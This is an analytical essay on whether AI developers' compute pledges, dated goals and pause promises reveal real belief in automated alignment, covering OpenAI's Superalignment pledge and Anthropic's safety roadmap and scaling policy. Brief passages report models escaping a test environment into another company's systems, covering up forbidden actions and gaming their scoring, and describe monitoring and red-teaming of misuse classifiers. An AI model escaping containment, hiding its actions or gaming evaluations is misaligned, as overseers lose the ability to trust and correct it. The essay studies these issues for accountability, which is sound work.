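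Witnesses testified about part of this history in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had shifted from research towards products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, as Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* also reported. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed a great deal of compute, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Press coverage of the trial seems to contain no testimony about the 20% pledge itself. The jury sided with Altman,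 according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its pledge.

### OpenAI's reading of the pledge

In a July 2024 US Senate letter, five senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research or, if it did not plan to honour the pledge, what percentage it was dedicating instead. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge, he did not need to give one. He added that OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman wrote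 the next day that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. Like Leike a year earlier, he omitted the July 2023 baseline for the 20%.

There is a fair amount to be said for OpenAI's reading. The announcement did say that many teams would contribute, and Superalignment's members could see their own budget better than anyone else's. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still be planning to deliver most of the compute late. It would even have had a good reason to, since 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips before they had built their automated researcher. (They were, however, asking for more than they got.)

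The weak part of this reading is its broad use of "safety". In 2023 OpenAI dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment, and said this was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation and bias. Kwon and Altman applied the pledge to safety in general, a much larger category that included work the company was already doing. The original pledge is most naturally read as 20% for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it. OpenAI has never published a figure under either reading. When The New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. The representative may have been confused, so the reply doesn't prove much, but it is an odd answer from a company that had made a large commitment to that work three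 years earlier.

### How growth shrinks a fixed promise

Even full delivery might have given safety research only a small share of OpenAI's compute, because the company promised a share of a fixed stock while its total was growing fast. If that total triples every year after July 2023, it reaches 3 times its original size after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. Tripling is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. An even split of the pledge provides 5% of the original stock each year, which by the start of the fourth year is about 0.2% of the total (5% divided by 27).

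| What the pledge might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 stock, split evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| The same total, with 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the last | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

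*Share of OpenAI's whole fleet at the start of each year, if compute triples annually.*

By the fourth year, the most generous reading requires about a hundred times as much compute as the least generous one. Slower growth would weaken the effect, but even if compute only doubled each year, the even split would still fall to 0.6% and the third reading to 2.5%.

In the second row, OpenAI would keep its promise to the letter without ever giving alignment more than 1% of its fleet. The longer it waits, the smaller the share it has to give, because the chips of 2023 shrink as a part of the total. The New Yorker valued the pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars. OpenAI has since committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to the company, and a billion dollars is less than 0.1% of that.

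The same arithmetic complicates the charge against OpenAI. The people who spoke to The New Yorker measured the team's 1–2% against the company's compute, which was presumably growing while they worked there. If it tripled smoothly over the first year, it averaged about 1.8 times its starting level, so 1–2% of it would equal roughly 2–4% of the July 2023 stock. If the pledge was split evenly across the years, OpenAI had to provide 5% of that stock in the first year, and other teams' work on superintelligence alignment could have made up the difference. As most people read the announcement, OpenAI had to provide at least five times what the team got. The pledge bound OpenAI to so little that the team's complaints and a literal defence of the pledge could both be accurate.

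### The 20% spent on monitoring

A second 20% figure appeared in August 2026, but it measures the overhead of monitoring. OpenAI had expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models after some of its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The overhead varies a great deal from one kind of work to another.

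At a 20% overhead, a developer with 100 units of compute that monitors inference using 10 of them spends 2 units on monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI has not said how much of its compute it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* nevertheless referred to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models. That share would be too high even for a cluster used only for monitored inference and the monitoring itself, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of inference would be a sixth of the total.

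Monitoring costs OpenAI money, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass that cost on to customers. But it is a running cost of using models that OpenAI does not fully trust, and it produces no research on how to align their successors. Under Altman's wording, it might still count towards the pledge as a safety effort. August 2026 falls in the pledge's fourth year, when an even split across the years requires about 0.2% of OpenAI's compute. If the monitored inference took up 1% of that compute, the monitoring would cover the year's share even if OpenAI ran no alignment experiments.

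### What developers disclose now

Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has published the share of its compute it devotes to safety. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three regular public measures of AI development. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

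Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all compute is lower. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% were research, 6% of it would be a little over 4% of the total. Gan also notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's share.

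A second figure in the disclosure, 12%, bears more directly on automated alignment, but news outlets interpreted it differently. Soni wrote that safety's share of compute rose to 12% in research that AI carried out, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agreed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reported that AI-led research used 12% of all research compute. If Soni is right, safety's share of compute was twice as large in AI-led research as in Anthropic's research overall, which is what one would expect of a company acting on a belief in automated alignment. However, the figure covers only one week, and safety work is broader than alignment.

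Compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Anthropic has pointed out. Staff figures are no better. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. The first three companies called the estimate too low, but all declined to give their own numbers.

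### Relabelling

A developer that has promised a share of compute to safety can meet the promise by changing what it calls safety, because much of the work serves both safety and capabilities. OpenAI's alignment team was built around training models with human feedback, which made the models better behaved and also much better products. Automated alignment is an extreme case, because a single training run produces a model that can do both alignment and capability research.

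Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research compute for work that helps only safety, 74% for work that helps only capability, and 20% for work that helps both. It can truthfully report its safety share as either 6% or 26%. If it is under pressure to show a higher figure, it can reclassify the 20% as safety research without moving any compute, and the researchers doing that work may honestly think the label is right.

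*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, however much it also helps safety. This strict rule would stop a strategic optimist from describing most of its product development as automated alignment, which a loose rule would allow. But it would also classify the training of an automated alignment researcher as capabilities work. A sincere optimist that sees this training run as its most important safety project would therefore report only a tiny share of its compute as safety research.

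The best remedy is probably to report mixed work separately, so that outsiders can apply whichever rule they prefer. Auditors could also consider whether a project would have gone ahead without the promise. They can't observe this directly, but they can compare the allocation with an audited baseline from before the promise and credit only the increase.

### Terms of a binding allocation

The Superalignment pledge failed at several points that a contract could have covered, starting with the total from which the promised share was calculated. A binding promise should be a share of all the compute the developer uses in each period, so that it grows with the company. It should count all the compute used, not only the compute owned, because developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the two for this reason. Dean and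 Larsen would convert every chip into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less. A developer that put its alignment team on the worst cluster would then have to give the team more chips to keep its promise.

The schedule should be quarterly, as OpenAI's budgets were, with no credit for promises about later years. A developer that falls behind should owe the percentage it missed, measured against its fleet when it catches up. Otherwise it could miss 5% in the first year, return the same number of chip-hours at the start of the fourth, and give up only 0.2% of its larger fleet. Early compute is also worth more, since in Gan's model safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces every later risk.

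Developers may object to promising a fixed share of compute because nobody knows how much alignment will need. Gan tested something close to this objection in a simulation of one regulated company in an invented scenario, comparing constant shares chosen in advance with shares chosen once it was clear how well safety research works. Committing early did little harm, except where safety work also advanced capability. This is modest evidence that inflexibility is a smaller problem than relabelling.

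A compute pledge needs a written definition of eligible work, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify. The phrase in OpenAI's pledge, "superintelligence alignment", would have been a reasonable start if OpenAI had kept to it, because it excludes content filters, customer security and the monitoring of current models.

The power to refuse requests may matter most in practice. At OpenAI, the executives who turned down the team's requests were also responsible for the rest of the company's research and products, and they did not have to explain their refusals. Under a binding allocation, the head of alignment would control the reserved compute, and other teams could borrow it only with that person's consent. An executive overriding that person's decision would have to give written reasons to the board and the auditor.

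In the audit Dean and Larsen propose, companies would log the owner, chips, time, code and data for every job, and publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks. Each report would describe about 30 projects that aren't capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, and a third party would verify the report. Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to measures such as its compute figures. Outsiders may not be able to detect hidden or mislabelled computing, which is a harder technical problem.

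Dean and Larsen also want legal liability for false reports, which they think would make chief executives check their own figures. Such liability punishes lying, but a company that openly reported a shortfall would owe nothing, so there needs to be a separate penalty for delivering less compute than promised. Suppose a developer promises $2 billion of compute to alignment, delivers half, and earns an extra $1.5 billion by using the rest on products. If auditors catch half of such shortfalls, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion to make breaking the promise unprofitable. The money could go to alignment researchers outside the company, so that the work would still happen.

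### Priority for safety and belief in automation

An allocation with these terms would be informative if it were well above what the developer would have spent anyway. Suppose it requires an extra $1 billion of compute for alignment, and being believed is worth $500 million to the developer. A developer that values the resulting research at $800 million would sign, because its net cost of $200 million is less than the benefit of being believed. One that values the research at only $100 million would refuse, because its net cost of $900 million exceeds that benefit.

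Delivering promised compute separates developers by how much they care about alignment research. As with any safety budget, a developer may care because it trusts automation or because it fears that automation will fail. OpenAI's failure to fund Superalignment is therefore better evidence about its priorities in 2023 and 2024 than about whether its leaders thought automated alignment would work.

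A developer could try to close this gap by reserving part of the allocation for alignment research led by AI systems. If the developer cares about alignment, this would be evidence that it believes in automation, since a developer with doubts would rather keep the compute for human-led projects. But a company that cared little about alignment could easily accept the same terms, because research agents built for alignment can also help it develop its next product. Outsiders can therefore learn most from this commitment when the developer has already shown, through spending with no commercial use, that it wants the problem solved.

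## Dated goals and who decided whether they were met

A compute budget can show how much a developer cares about alignment research, but a forecast can show more directly how well the developer expects that research to go. Unlike a general statement such as "We are optimistic about automated alignment," a forecast such as "An AI system will do this by the end of next year" can turn out false, so a developer that doubts it has some reason not to make it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published dated goals that bear on automated alignment and have reported on several of them, but so far each company has decided for itself whether it met them.

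### What a developer has to fix in advance

A prediction works as a signal if it has a date, a measurable outcome that the developer fixed beforehand, an independent judge and a penalty for missing. Without a date, the developer can always say that success is still coming. If it can choose the outcome later, it can choose one it has already reached. A judge that the developer employs has reason to be lenient, and without a penalty, a developer that doubts the prediction can make it anyway.

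Forecasters can easily specify a date and an outcome. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, put an 85% probability on the forecast that by the end of August 2026 a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of programming skill whose results anyone could look up.

In medicine, researchers who run a clinical trial now state on a public register, before they have results, which outcome will count as success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large American trials of treatments for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard for such trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things may also have changed, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had been picking whichever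 outcome looked best.

Someone still has to check whether researchers followed the plans they registered. Because the plans were on record, Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, could check 67 trials in five leading journals against them. They found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a letter of correction.

AI developers mostly publish goals, which are weaker evidence of what they believe than forecasts are. A company may set an ambitious date to motivate its staff while expecting to miss it, in which case neither the goal nor the miss shows what it expected. A goal becomes a forecast only if the company also says how likely it is to succeed.

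### What overstated confidence costs

A scoring rule converts a stated probability and a result into a penalty. The rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect the smallest penalty when they state the probability they believe. One proper rule, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 after a success and 0.64 after a failure.

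Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $5 billion times its Brier score on some alignment goal.

| Stated chance | Pays if it succeeds | Pays if it fails | Expected payment if it privately believes 30% | Expected payment if it privately believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2.45 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.05 billion |
| 80% | $0.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

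A developer that puts the probability at 30% but publicly states 80% raises its expected payment by $1.25 billion. Whether that deters it depends on how much it gains from being believed. If each extra percentage point of publicly stated confidence is worth $10 million, overstating by 50 points gains it $500 million, which is less than the added cost, so the exaggeration isn't worth making.

A smaller exaggeration is still profitable. Overstating the chance by a fraction d gains the developer d billion dollars and costs it an expected 5d² billion. The net gain is largest when d is 0.1, so the developer would say 40%. If the stake were $1 billion instead of $5 billion, the most profitable exaggeration would be 50 percentage points, and the developer would say 80%. The lower the stake, the more outsiders should discount a stated probability, and for most corporate forecasts the stake is zero.

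One result is also too little to show that a forecaster is overconfident, since events given an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Ten such forecasts would be better evidence, because if they were independent and the odds were right, the chance of three or fewer coming true would be less than one in a thousand.

### OpenAI's research intern

Jakub Pachocki and Sam Altman announced two dated goals in October 2025 on the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*. Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate" its researchers by using a significant amount of compute. By March 2028, it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher that could deliver larger projects on its own. The Information called this a "very specific prediction". Altman called both dates plausible but added,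 "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

The goals had specific dates but vague outcomes. Neither man said on the livestream how much acceleration would be meaningful or how OpenAI would measure it. In March 2026, Pachocki gave part of a definition in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), describing a system that could take over tasks "that would take a person a few days". In April, an interviewer on the podcast *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026) asked him how he would know when OpenAI had met the goal. He said an intern would differ from a full researcher in how long it could work "mostly autonomously", or in how specific its instructions had to be.

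On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had made the "few days" standard public more than five months earlier, so it did not invent that part to fit the result. But "under human direction" sounds weaker than "mostly autonomously", and the definition no longer mentions acceleration or the number of GPUs. OpenAI did report that many of its staff had the impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. The definition also leaves out a success rate, so a system that finished only one three-day task in ten would fit it.

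OpenAI's best-known evidence is that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. But an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, and an agent can run that long without producing anything useful. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, likewise took the figure to show how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents replace. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but noted that its compute had grown too.

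The figures on completed tasks are closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are at most one working day long, while the definition is about tasks of a few days.

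The announcement could still be true. In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, and human interns need interventions too. But whether OpenAI met its goal depends heavily on how the goal is worded. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, put the chance that the announcement satisfies a similar milestone at 43%, mainly because that milestone calls for an "autonomous" system.

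Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing figures that weaken its own case, such as the rate of interventions, but outsiders can't rerun the classifier or see the tasks.

Even an independent verdict would have shown little about whether OpenAI believed in automated alignment, because the goal was to automate research in general. A developer that doubted automated alignment would still want such a system for its products, and would be about as likely to build it. Pachocki treated automating research and solving alignment as separate questions. In April he said that he did not expect a system in 2026 that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment", and he published his warning about unsolved alignment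 on the day OpenAI declared the intern goal met.

The goal for March 2028 has the same weakness, but OpenAI still has 15 months to fix it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said the aim was to have a true automated AI researcher by then "and define what that means". OpenAI would make the goal a test by publishing the definition in 2027, since it can hardly fail if it waits to define the term until it announces that it has met the goal.

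OpenAI has previously written such definitions early. In April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities, set a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mantic's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes the threshold as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. That effect is still hard to measure, but the definition includes a comparison and a baseline.

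### The Superalignment deadline

OpenAI set its one deadline for alignment itself earlier, in July 2023, when it gave itself four years to solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment. That deadline falls in July 2027. The goal had an outside judge of sorts, the machine learning and safety community, but OpenAI did not say who would speak for that community, and it set no penalty for missing the goal.

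In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and then have it solve the alignment problem by July 2027. That deadline is seven months away, but OpenAI now expects an automated AI researcher in March 2028, eight months too late. Unless less capable systems can solve the problem, OpenAI will miss the deadline by its own timetable.

OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the date or set a new one. It disbanded the team in 2024, and its September 2026 post on research automation does not mention the deadline. This silence is weak evidence of insincerity. A company that had sincerely changed its mind could have published a revised date and explained what it had learned, but a company can also forget a goal once the people who cared about it have left. The silence is better evidence that OpenAI faced no penalty for dropping the goal, since it could let the goal lapse without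 explaining itself to anyone.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has kept a much better record. In February 2026, under its main safety policy, it published dated goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the goals with a reason, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording. The company also stated how confident it was about several goals. It withholds some sensitive details from the public, but all full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the full version.

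| Goal | Stated confidence | Original target | Result, as Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | High | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | High | April 1, 2026 | Finished by April 2 |
| Finish the first phase of a very secure mock research environment | None given | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
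| Publish proposals for policymakers | None given | July 1, 2026 | Finished by July 8 |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | High for some parts, moderate for others | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 |
| Build an internal method that beats outside hackers at finding flaws | Moderate | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

The last of these is the most impressive, and it involved automating safety work. Anthropic uses AI filters called classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. It built an automated system to look for the same kind of flaw and compared its results with the outsiders' on eight questions and three generations of filter. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the humans had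 weeks or months.

Anthropic judged the contest itself, but it had described the comparison in February, so it had less room to choose a flattering one afterwards. The result is evidence that AI can take over one kind of safety research. But that kind has an unusually clear measure of success, and it protects against people misusing a model rather than a model misbehaving by itself.

The mock research environment shows how revising a date can make a record look better. The first phase was to list what Anthropic would need to run its work under extreme security and estimate the cost. On May 5, ten days before this was due, Anthropic moved the target to September 30 because it wanted the same people to work on more general security improvements first. The reason was sensible, and Anthropic gave it before the deadline passed. The archive now lists the goal as completed on September 30, which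 is exactly on time by the revised date but four and a half months after the original one. Anthropic went beyond an inventory and built prototypes, but did little on the physical security controls that the project was also meant to cover.

The alignment goal matters most here. Anthropic promised to maintain a public constitution describing how Claude should behave, to check a sample of its training data against that constitution, and to audit its models' behaviour. The audits would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, meaning that it would try hard to prove those arguments wrong.

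Anthropic retired the goal in its current form on October 19, eighteen days after the target date, and said it was considering which goals would be most effective for alignment. It reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and that interpretability had become an important part of its audits. It said it had stopped routinely checking training data because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also said it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

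These reasons are candid and mostly reasonable. A check that finds nothing new may be wasted effort, although it may also be a poor check. The shortfall in red-teaming is harder to excuse. Anthropic says it tries not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute", but it gives no other reason for doing less red-teaming than it planned. It had also expressed high confidence in the parts of the audit that did not depend on interpretability, which appear to have included the red-teaming.

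By calling the alignment audit goal "retired", Anthropic avoided ruling on whether the goal had been met. That ruling could have greatly changed its forecasting record. If "high confidence" means 90% and "moderate" means 60%, the Brier scores for the three other goals with a stated confidence add up to 0.18. If an outside judge had counted the audit as a miss at 90%, it would have added 0.81.

Even meeting the goal in full would have provided little evidence about automated alignment, because the goal listed actions for Anthropic to take and set no standard for how well its models had to behave. A developer that privately expected alignment to fail could have run every audit on schedule. The Roadmap's main purpose is also internal, as Anthropic calls it a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together, and it may well do that.

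Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal, apart from a standing promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them. A review in January could be an occasion to set a new one. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic has delayed its next models by six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would extend the delay after the review if it was not satisfied with its progress. If Anthropic published its criteria beforehand, outsiders could check whether it had met them.

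### Interpretability by 2027

Amodei had set a more ambitious target in April 2025, writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic has less than a month left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and about 13 months if it means before the year ends.

In the same essay he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal was for a very similar outcome, but its date is more than two years before that range begins. Anyone who took 2027 as his forecast would have overestimated his confidence.

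The goal also lacked a measure of success, although the essay described an experiment that could have provided a good one. Anthropic had asked one team to plant a fault in a model and several others to find it, and some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools. Amodei could have said what share of such faults the tools would have to catch and how many false alarms he would allow.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden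 actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Interpretability tools now support some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

That last admission is the closest thing to a verdict on Amodei's target, and it means Anthropic had not reached it by the start of December. The change of priorities doesn't abandon the target, because the 2027 goal was about detecting misbehaviour, and the team is now working on that more directly than before. It has moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's workings, which is closer to Amodei's MRI.

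Some doubted the target from the start. A researcher who no longer believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards wrote *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* in reply to the kind of argument Amodei made. Google DeepMind's team also gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical work. Smith and colleagues described that change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a year before Lindsey's update. The two rival teams probably made the same change because the original problem was harder than they had hoped.

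The pessimists may also be wrong. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that about 90% of the neuron functions his team had examined in one large language model had a single main job. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the work important but thought the excitement about it was excessive, and he did not conclude that interpretability would soon be solved.

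Anthropic's conduct here looks more like a sincere forecaster's than a strategic one's, because the team changed its plans when the evidence changed and publicly explained why. But nobody had to announce whether the company was on track to meet its 2027 goal, so readers have to work this out from two essays written 20 months apart.

### A prediction that would meet the standard

A developer that believed in automated alignment could publish something like this:

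> By 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2027, our AI research system will find and repair hidden faults in copies of our most capable released model, without human help. An outside evaluator will train twelve copies of the model to misbehave, each in a different way, and will not tell us how. For at least four of these faults, no public test exists today. Our system will have 30 days and a fixed amount of compute, which we state in an annex. Once it starts, nobody at our company may suggest ideas, edit its code or choose among its results. We succeed if at least nine of the twelve repaired copies misbehave at least 80% less often than before, on tests that neither we nor our system has seen, and if none of those nine loses more than 2% on the evaluator's test of general ability. If our system tampers with the scoring, we fail. The evaluator alone decides the result and publishes it. If it has not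 certified success by the deadline, we have missed. We put our chance of success at 80%. If we miss, the $3 billion we have placed in escrow goes to alignment researchers who do not work for us. We cannot change these terms.

Developers already have most of what they need to set such goals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents did better with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The rule that a goal counts as missed if nothing is published comes from forecasting sites. For example, Mantic lists a question about automated AI research that resolves as "no" if no company has published the required statement by the end of 2027.

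The goal includes hidden tests because some of Anthropic's automated researchers gamed their scoring in 2026. The four faults without a public test would force the system to work out for itself how to measure a problem, which Cotton-Barratt considers among the hardest parts of the research. The threshold should also leave the outcome in real doubt, since Claude's results on known kinds of failure varied widely in August and 80% on nine unfamiliar faults would therefore be demanding.

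The deposit separates believers from doubters only if it is the right size. Suppose being believed is worth $1 billion to a developer. A developer that privately sees an 80% chance of meeting the goal should accept a $3 billion deposit, while one that sees a 30% chance should refuse it. The evaluator would also need to be paid in full in advance, so that neither side could use the fee to influence the verdict.

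A sceptic could fairly object that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and that no evaluator could run this test on a system much smarter than itself. A developer might therefore sign sincerely and still doubt that AI could align a superintelligence. It could answer part of the objection by signing a new version each year that requires its system to repair a model more capable than itself, as Claude Sonnet 5 tried to do with an early version of Opus 4.8. If the developer's confidence fell as the gap between the two models grew, the deposits it was willing to make would show roughly how large the gap could get before it stopped being optimistic.

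## Promises to pause, and how they were rewritten

A developer can stake its own progress, rather than money, on its safety research by committing to a pause trigger. This is a condition, set in advance, under which the developer must stop training or releasing models, usually because they have become dangerous before it has safeguards to match. As with a financial penalty, a developer that expects its safety research to keep up expects to lose little by committing, while one with private doubts risks losing revenue and perhaps its competitive position.

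Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew most of it in February 2026.

### Why a doubter expects to pay more

A fixed penalty is the same however late the safeguards are, but a pause lasts until they are ready. A doubter therefore expects a pause to be both more likely and longer than an optimist does. Suppose an optimist sees a 10% chance that its safeguards will be late and expects a two-month delay if they are, while a doubter sees a 60% chance and expects a one-year delay. On average, the optimist expects to pause for 0.2 months and the doubter for 7.2 months, 36 times as long. Under a fixed penalty, the doubter would expect to pay only six times as much.

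If each month of pausing costs $3 billion, the promise costs the optimist $0.6 billion and the doubter $21.6 billion. If being believed is worth $5 billion to each, only the optimist should promise. But the doubter will promise too if it thinks there is less than about a 14% chance that it would really have to stop, because a year's pause would cost it $36 billion.

A developer can lower that chance by rewriting the promise before its models reach the threshold, or by judging that they have not reached it yet.

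### The original promise

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) describes the original version as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It specified levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

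PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy, whose levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. By May 2025, the wording sounded considerably firmer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections.

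The promise did change what Anthropic built. To meet level 3, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed better filters against requests for help with weapons. It also admitted small breaches, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

But a developer can also meet a standard by narrowing it. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic revised the level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats at that level did not depend on the few employees who might manage such a theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic could make the change without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

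### The escape clause

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy institute GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

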